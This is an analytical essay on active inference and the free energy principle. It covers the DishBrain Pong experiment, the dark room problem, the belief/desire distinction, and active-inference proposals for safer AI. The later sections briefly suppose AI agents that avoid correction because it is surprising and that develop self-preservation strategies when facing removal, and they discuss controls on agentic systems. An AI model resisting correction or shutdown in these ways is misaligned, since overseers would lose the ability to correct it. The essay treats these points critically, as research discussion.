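The lizard's goal can be translated into active inference. Up to a constant, its reward, −(T − T*)², is the logarithm of a bell curve with variance 1/2, so it can become a prior preference. *What is value*, a 2012 paper on active inference, shows more generally how prior beliefs can replace cost functions. But the translation doesn't preserve how the lizard learns. If somebody moves a PPO lizard's favourite warm rock, the lizard may keep running to the old spot until enough poor rewards have changed its habits. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings could change course as soon as it saw the rock in a new place.

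Leventov still preferred active inference because it is more general. Citing a 2022 paper by Barp and colleagues, he said that it contains RL as a limiting case and that the reverse isn't true. The formula for expected free energy suggests why. If observations contain no random noise, the uncertainty term vanishes and leaves

G(π) = KL(q(o|π) || p̃(o)) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − H(q(o|π))

If ln p̃(o) is the reward, minimising G means maximising expected reward plus a bonus for varied outcomes. Maximum-entropy RL adds a similar bonus, though usually for varied actions. Without the bonus, minimising G is ordinary reward maximisation.

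This doesn't make active inference a better explanation of the lizard. The limit recovers the kind of quantity PPO tries to maximise but omits the steps PPO takes to do so. One also has to know already that the lizard runs RL to pick that limit. Beck, who defends the FEP, doesn't agree that active inference is more general. In the comments he called the two approaches equally expressive and recommended RL for cases where one knows the reward function and how the world works. Generality would be more useful for a real lizard, whose algorithm nobody knows, provided that the general theory predicted something about it.

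Byrnes also has a smaller complaint, that FEP writers sometimes blur the difference between evolution and learning within a lifetime. In the lizard's case, evolution would have fixed the set point, while the lizard learns during its life where the warm rocks are.

### Neurons playing Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system of mouse or human cortical neurons grown on a chip covered in electrodes and connected to a simplified game of Pong. Friston was on the team.

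Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The electrode used indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached the paddle. Software moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two sets of regions in the culture was more active.

The neurons got electrical feedback rather than a reward in the usual sense. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the electrodes fired at random places and times for four seconds, and after a pause the ball set off again in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons minimise free energy, they should learn to hit the ball to avoid the unpredictable stimulation.

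| Group | Sessions | Separate cultures, chips or seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Resting neurons, no information about the ball | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Chips with growth medium but no cells | 80 | 6 chips |
| Simulated paddle driven by random noise | 38 | 3 random seeds |

The main measure was average rally length (hits per miss) in the first 5 minutes of a session and in the last 15. Only the mouse and human neurons playing the game improved (t = 6.15 and t = 10.44), and in the last 15 minutes both did better than every control. The human neurons had started out worse than the empty chips and the random paddle, so part of their gain only brought them level with those controls. Cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

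A follow-up with 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures got the standard signals, some got silence after a miss, and some got no feedback as the ball kept bouncing. Rallies got longer over time only with the standard signals.

A reader of Leventov's post estimated from the paper's charts that the average rally was roughly one hit. The paddle seemed to take up almost half the screen, so luck alone would give about that. With a 50 per cent chance of returning each ball, the expected number of hits before a miss is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and a 60 per cent chance would raise it to 1.5. This doesn't explain why the neurons beat controls that played the same game, but it does suggest that "learned to play Pong" is a generous description.

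The p-values are tiny (3.92 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the human neurons), but they don't measure the size of the effect, and they probably overstate the evidence. If each of the eleven cultures were one data point, t = 10.44 would give a p-value of about one in a million. The published figure implies that the analysis counted each session separately, although sessions with the same culture aren't independent. Kagan and colleagues also didn't randomise the experiments or blind the people running them, though they did hide the conditions where possible before the final analysis. Byrnes believes that the neurons never learned and that the result came from p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant) and cherry-picking. These weaknesses make his explanation possible but don't prove it.

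Even if the neurons did learn, predictability may not be why. The signal after a miss also had twice the voltage of the signal after a hit, a twentieth of the pulse rate and forty times the duration. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist whose work Leventov cites in support of active inference, told Scientific American that it wasn't yet clear whether the neurons were seeking predictability or responding to something else about the signals. A cleaner test would keep the voltage, rate and duration the same after every miss, and give some cultures a fixed pattern and others a random one.

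Leventov argued that the experiment would be hard to understand without active inference. He thought the alternative was to simulate every connection, which nobody had managed even for a worm with 302 neurons. When questioned, he said that he had only skimmed the paper beyond the abstract, and that one could equally say the neurons were doing maximum-entropy RL. If so, explaining DishBrain doesn't require the FEP. Kagan and colleagues did choose random stimulation as the penalty because of the FEP, so the principle deserves some credit for the experiment itself.

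In support of his doubts about the neuron experiment, Byrnes linked to a letter by Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, which reported a widespread negative reaction among scientists. A commenter pointed out that the letter objected to words like "sentience" and "intelligence" and didn't analyse the experiment, and Byrnes agreed. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a modest technical sense, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. The original paper defines the word as being "responsive to sensory impressions".

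Later work hasn't settled the matter either. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi et al., 2025) compared DishBrain cultures with three RL algorithms, including PPO. Each algorithm got 70 rallies of practice, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. Rally length improved for the cultures but not for the algorithms. But such algorithms usually need far more practice, so the cultures outperformed algorithms that had barely begun training. The study also comes largely from the laboratory that built DishBrain, so it isn't an independent replication.

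Strong (2024) reported in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory* that even a non-living gel got better at a simulated game of Pong. Strong told ScienceAlert that the gel had shown memory but had not yet been shown to learn. Getting better at Pong is therefore, on its own, poor evidence for any particular theory of neurons.

### The dark room

When a commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind about active inference if the DishBrain result held up, he said no. He thinks of the cortex as an intricate learning machine with genetically specified layers, columns and loops through the thalamus. Loose neurons in a dish have lost that arrangement. He compares the experiment to taking a car apart, shaking the pieces in a dumpster and seeing whether it can drive. If one type of neuron did avoid unpredictable input, he would guess that this was incidental and didn't apply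 to the brain's thousands of other types.

He also thinks everyday behaviour contradicts the idea that brains act to minimise prediction error, because people enjoy stage magic and seek out toys that behave strangely. Philosophers call a sharper version of this objection the dark room problem. If animals just want to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? After a minute in such a room, an animal might expect continued darkness with a probability of 0.99, so the surprise of seeing it would be only about 0.01 nats.

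The usual answer is that surprise depends on the whole generative model. A model of a healthy animal predicts food as well as light or darkness. If it gives starvation a probability of 0.001, starving has a surprise of 6.9 nats, so the animal should leave the room and eat. *The Problems with Prediction* argues that such answers get harder to defend whether the theory is broad or narrow. If it covers all life, its defenders have to explain how organisms without brains minimise surprise. Narrowing it makes it harder to specify the niche that an animal expects to live in.

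Byrnes objects that this answer undercuts DishBrain. The experiment is supposed to show that neurons avoid input they can't predict, in the ordinary sense of "predict", so defenders can't redefine surprise to include hunger to answer the dark room problem. A defender could reply that one model can cover both cases, and that a dish of neurons has fewer things to expect. That reply is coherent, but it requires someone to specify the neurons' model.

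The cultures that got silence after a miss had longer rallies than the cultures with no feedback. On the plain reading, they might have learned to miss instead, because silence is about as predictable as input can be. Kagan and colleagues suggest that a miss still led to uncertainty, because the ball restarted in a random direction. They also measured the entropy of the neurons' own activity as a stand-in for surprise. It was higher after silence than after random stimulation, yet the cultures that got silence didn't improve over time. They explain this by distinguishing the neurons' internal entropy from the entropy of the incoming signals. Without a stated generative model, the theory doesn't determine which of the two should count, and Kagan and colleagues leave the modelling to future work.

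## Beliefs, wants and proposals to build safer AI on active inference

An agent that predicts one thing and observes another can remove the mismatch by changing the prediction or by changing the world. Active inference describes both with the same mathematics, and its supporters see this as a strength. Byrnes argues that a brain must use at least partly different algorithms for the two, because the feedback for each is different.

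Suppose a driver expects the next traffic light to be green and it is red. Red is what the driver should have predicted, so the observation shows how to correct the driver's model. This is self-supervised learning, which Byrnes agrees the cortex does. Now suppose the driver takes the ring road and gets to work late. The late arrival doesn't show which other route would have been faster, or whether any would. The driver has to try other routes to find out, which is reinforcement learning (RL).

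Byrnes notes that many RL systems contain a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming, and an "actor", which picks actions. The critic finds out how wrong its estimates were, so it can learn directly from its errors, but the actor can't. Byrnes thinks that in the human brain even the critic is separate from the generative model, with the critic centred on the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex) and the model on the cortex.

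The argument is weaker for simple movements. In one version of active inference, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match. Here the error does show what to do, because an arm that feels too low needs to go up. Choosing a route is different, and even active inference's own mathematics treats it separately. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum stress in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that variational free energy, which an agent minimises to interpret what it has observed, differs from expected free energy, which it uses to choose plans.

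In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov accepts that brains and machines almost always implement perception and action separately, but he denies that it is counterproductive to study perception and action as one system. His example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each network learns from the other, so nobody can predict what the GAN will do by looking at either alone. He also quotes Anil Seth's *Being You*, which argues that perception has no point without action and that people perceive the world in whatever way is useful to them.

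Seth is right that the driver notices traffic lights and ignores most shop windows. But having to study two processes together doesn't make them one process. An engineer whose GAN keeps producing bad images still needs to know which network is which, because the two are trained on opposing objectives.

### Wanting what you don't expect

In December 2024, Byrnes added an objection that doesn't depend on machine learning. People want things they don't expect, such as a lottery win, and expect things they don't want, such as a traffic jam. Byrnes considers this obvious and "deeply incompatible with the very foundation of Active Inference theory". He says he has yet to see anyone deal with it in a way that makes sense to him.

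Philosophers had been arguing about the problem for years, usually in discussions of predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and works to reduce the errors. Many follow David Hume in treating beliefs and desires as different kinds of mental state. On this view, a belief that doesn't match the world should change, while a desire that doesn't match gives the person a reason to change the world.

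Some predictive-processing theories don't treat desires as separate from beliefs. On these theories, a hungry animal keeps predicting a full stomach and eats to make the prediction come true. Andy Clark defends such a view in *Beyond desire?* (2020), where desires emerge as webs of prior beliefs. Junker and colleagues call such theories "optimistic" because the animal has to go on expecting good things that often don't come.

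Junker and colleagues discuss a problem with this that the philosopher Colin Klein raised. Suppose a thirsty person drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction must resist evidence, or a few thirsty hours would teach the person not to expect water. But if the water turns out to be contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. A theorist can add an exception for contaminated water, then another for the next hazard, and so on without end. It is much simpler to say that the person still believes the same things about thirst but no longer wants the water.

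Active inference has had a better answer since 2015, when Friston and colleagues introduced expected free energy. In the usual computer models, the agent stores its beliefs about what each situation looks like in a table called A, its beliefs about how situations change in a table called B, and its prior preferences in a table called C. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue environment. It can learn that everything is blue by updating A, without changing C. They conclude that C contains desires, even if its designers call them something else.

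Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They argue that active-inference models of motor control don't need desires, while models of decisions include terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. They illustrate this by simulating an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

A job application shows how this works in numbers. An applicant thinks an application has a 10 per cent chance of producing an offer, and has a prior preference of 0.9 for an offer and 0.1 for no offer. Employers' letters are perfectly clear, so expected free energy is just the divergence between the expected outcomes and the preferred ones. For applying, it is

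G = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.758

| Plan | Expected chance of an offer | Preference for an offer | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 2.303 |
| Apply | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.758 |
| Apply where a friend does the hiring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Accept a guaranteed job | 1 | 0.9 | 0.105 |

If the only options are to apply or do nothing, the applicant applies, while expecting to fail. So an active-inference agent *can* want what it doesn't expect. (The last two rows show an oddity. The agent would choose a 90 per cent chance of an offer over a certain one, because it tries to match the preferred distribution instead of getting as many offers as possible.)

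But the calculation needs two probabilities for the same event, 0.1 as a belief and 0.9 as a preference, and a different rule for updating each. Suppose the belief comes from a tally of 1 offer in 10 applications, and the applicant then fails ten more times. The tally becomes 1 in 20, and the belief sensibly falls to 0.05. If the preference came from a tally of 9 in 10 and followed the same rule, it would fall to 9 in 20, or 0.45. The applicant would then slightly prefer *not* to get an offer, merely because offers are rare.

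Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 method by Sajid and colleagues in which an agent learns its preferences by Bayesian updating, so it comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. In simulations where the agent ran into obstacles more often than it reached the goal, it learned to seek out obstacles.

Junker and colleagues therefore see a dilemma for predictive processing. If it keeps a single kind of state and a single updating rule, it can't explain how people change what they want while their beliefs stay the same. If it adds desires with their own updating rule, it can explain this, but it ends up looking much like RL or Bayesian decision theory, which already separate probability from value.

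Not everyone in the field accepts the choice. *Hierarchical Active Inference* treats the value of an outcome as the logarithm of its prior probability, with no separate representation of value. Krupnik (2025) argues in *Born to act* that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. He redefines desire as a chain of inferences that starts with a person's general emotional state and ends with how strongly they favour particular actions. Proposals like these may let theorists call everything a "belief", but theorists would still have to explain why ten rejections should lower the applicant's expectations without changing what the applicant wants.

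Byrnes's objection therefore succeeds against the optimistic theories. Models with a separate table of preferences can represent the difference between beliefs and wants, so the objection fails against them on that point. But they do this by giving up some of the unification that made the theory attractive.

### Wishful thinking

Byrnes thinks the distinction between wants and beliefs matters for AGI design because an agent that mixes them up is prone to wishful thinking. People are only mildly prone to it. Byrnes says, for example, that he doesn't keep opening his wallet in the hope of finding a giant wad of cash. He thinks the human brain avoids the problem by using separate learning rules. Errors in predicting sensations update the world model, and errors in predicting reward update the critic, so reward doesn't directly change the world model.

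Byrnes accuses FEP researchers of making the problem worse by combining desires, plans and beliefs in one framework. He read Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty* early on, and says much of his later progress consisted of unlearning ideas from it.

If a machine running a chemical plant became more confident that the pressure was safe because it wanted the pressure to be safe, good goals would make it more dangerous. The obstacle-seeking agent made the reverse mistake of coming to want whatever happened often. An active-inference agent with separate preferences and separate updating rules needn't make either mistake, but it avoids them because of that separation, which is the reason Byrnes gives.

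### Leventov, Beck and Kulveit on safer AI

Leventov's case for using active inference in AI safety starts from the point that nobody knew in 2023 whether the first AGI would be an RL agent, a system related to language models, a swarm of simpler systems or something else, or how its design would change afterwards. Safety research that deals only with rewards may therefore not apply to the AGI that gets built. Leventov considers language models agents, for example, but doesn't think the concept of reward applies to them.

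He wants concepts that would still apply if AI designs changed. In his version of active inference, goals are "just beliefs about the future", and an agent is goal-directed if it believes it is an agent with goals. He hopes the same approach will clarify corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to accept correction. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as a theory of agency, which is how he uses it, from active inference as an architecture for building intelligent systems. The theory could be helpful even if nobody builds the architecture.

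Byrnes's point about wants and expectations is a problem for this definition of goals. A safety researcher needs to know whether an AI that forecasts a disaster is trying to prevent it or cause it, and "belief about the future" covers both unless the theory also specifies how the belief affects action. Leventov calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency because it assumes an agent can combine all its beliefs into one coherent set, which he thinks most agents can't do. He still expects it to be useful, as Newton's mechanics is despite being wrong.

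Beck, who values the FEP mainly as a way to define agents, offered something closer to a recipe. He was worried about RL systems that pursue a badly chosen reward to extremes, as when an AI told to end world hunger does so by killing everyone. He suggested replacing the reward with a distribution over actions and outcomes, in these steps:

1. Watch people make decisions in some area, and record how often each combination of action and outcome occurs.
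2. Train an agent to reproduce that distribution, so that on average it behaves as people do.
3. Choose a slightly better distribution of outcomes, and train a second agent to achieve it while keeping the distribution of actions the same.
4. If that works, repeat with another small change.

The oddity in the job example is an advantage here, because an agent that tries to match a distribution has no reason to maximize any one outcome. Beck acknowledged that some distributions of outcomes would be unreachable, so he proposed small steps.

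Byrnes likes the aim of building AIs that follow human norms and still do useful research, but he doubts that anyone could collect the necessary data. Many important human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about or recalling a memory. Even visible actions can be ambiguous, since an observer may not know whether somebody moved on purpose or because of a gust of wind. The outcomes people most want from an AGI, such as new inventions, are by definition absent from the data. Byrnes also thinks an AI needs trial and error to understand the world better than people do, which would reintroduce RL.

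The third step has a further gap, because keeping the overall frequency of each action fixed doesn't determine when the agent takes it. An AI bookkeeper could make as many bank transfers as a human bookkeeper but send them all to the wrong people. Beck would need a distribution that included the circumstances of each action, which makes the data even harder to get.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has applied active inference to language models. In a 2023 paper, he, Leventov and Clem von Stengel argued that the models fit the theory fairly well but lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. They expected that loop to close, and thought the models might then start to reduce their prediction errors by changing the world.

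By late 2026 the leading AI agents are language models that use tools and observe the results, which largely closes the loop between action and observation. That makes it more likely that AGI will arrive without the brain-like algorithm Byrnes has bet on, although he expects that algorithm to be more powerful. It also supports Leventov's refusal to assume a particular design, but his approach is useful only if developers can learn something about these agents from the general theory that they couldn't learn by studying language models directly.

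### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), IBM researcher Bo Wen proposes combining language models with active inference by writing an agent's tables in ordinary language. Table A would describe what the agent expects to observe in each situation, B would describe what its actions cause, and C would state its preferences. A language model would reason about free energy in words and pick a plan. Many such agents would work in layers, with human values at the top and each layer passing preferences down to the next.

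Keeping beliefs and preferences in separate, readable lists is a sensible response to wishful thinking. Some of the other safety claims are weaker. Wen suggests that an agent's drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility, but being corrected can itself be a surprise, so an agent might avoid it. Wen also argues that errors in a lower agent can't spread beyond its Markov blanket without approval from above. But a Markov blanket is only a statistical boundary and doesn't stop anything from crossing it. The approval step might stop errors from spreading, but an engineer could add one to any system of agents.

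A readable list of preferences also doesn't guarantee that the language model acts on it. Wen raises nearly the same worry about a rival approach, warning that models might learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with their behaviour. Wen also predicts that the agents may develop strategies to preserve themselves, and wants researchers to watch what obsolete agents do when they face removal.

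Wen calls the work conceptual and reports no experiments, but plans to test the design on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. The tests would also measure how well agents respond to human feedback and whether their preferences drift.

Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues that the same combination could free AI developers from having to design reward functions. The example is a robotic lab assistant whose enzyme test unexpectedly turns acidic. An RL assistant with a reward for finishing quickly might pour in a strong base and splash it about. The active-inference assistant has preferences for avoiding spills and protecting the enzymes, so it scores its options like this:

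| Option | Expected free energy |
|---|---|
| Measure the acidity, then add base carefully | 0.2 |
| Ask a human | 0.4 |
| Add base immediately | 0.6 |

The assistant picks the option with the lowest score, so it measures first. These numbers are illustrative, because Wen did not build such an assistant and left the details of computing expected free energy to later research.

The comparison is also unfair to RL. The active-inference assistant avoids spills because somebody gave it a preference for avoiding them. That preference plays the role of a reward, and a programmer could put the same thing in a reward function. Wen objects that reward designers would have to anticipate every hazard, but so would the people who write the preferences. A language model's general knowledge might fill in hazards that nobody listed, though it could do that for a reward function too. Wen acknowledges that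 agents which form their own objectives would raise concerns about their values, and recommends deploying them in stages.

In their 2026 paper *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, went further and ran a calculation. To measure how much agency an AI system has, they used a quantity called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it observes next. If three actions lead to three different observations, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, it is zero.

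The researchers tested this in a tiny simulated maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it can't leave that side. They set the agent's beliefs by hand and calculated its empowerment at three points.

| Where the agent is | Distinguishable choices | Empowerment (bits) |
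|---|---|---|
| At the start, not knowing where the cheese is | 2 | 1 |
| Trapped on the left or right | 1 | 0 |
| At the cue, knowing where the cheese is | 3 | 1.585 |

Until the agent visits the cue, going left and going right count as one choice because each has the same 50 per cent chance of cheese. The calculation shows how information can give an agent more control, and the result follows from ordinary active inference without an extra instruction to seek empowerment.

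Empowerment has problems as a measure of agency. Wilson and colleagues label the start of the maze intermediate agency, the trap low agency and the cue high agency, but all three labels can describe the same agent at different places in the maze. The result also depends on how the programmer divides up observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent already has maximum empowerment at the start, which is why the team designed a simpler one. If they had counted only the actions the agent would actually take given its preference for cheese, its empowerment would always have been zero, because it always makes the same choice.

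Wilson and colleagues also disagree with Wen about whether people can understand active-inference agents. They argue that an observer can inspect an agent's beliefs and preferences and trace each action back to them. Wen thinks that once the environment becomes complex, the usual numerical tables are no easier to read than a neural network's weights, and so wants to replace them with language. The maze is small enough to check by hand, so it can't show which of them is right about a large system.

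Their conclusions about governance go well beyond what they tested in the maze. They propose that physical constraints are the only controls that work on systems with no agency, and that highly agentic systems need social rules or changes to their preferences. They didn't apply any controls to the simulated agent, and they didn't measure the empowerment of a real AI system.
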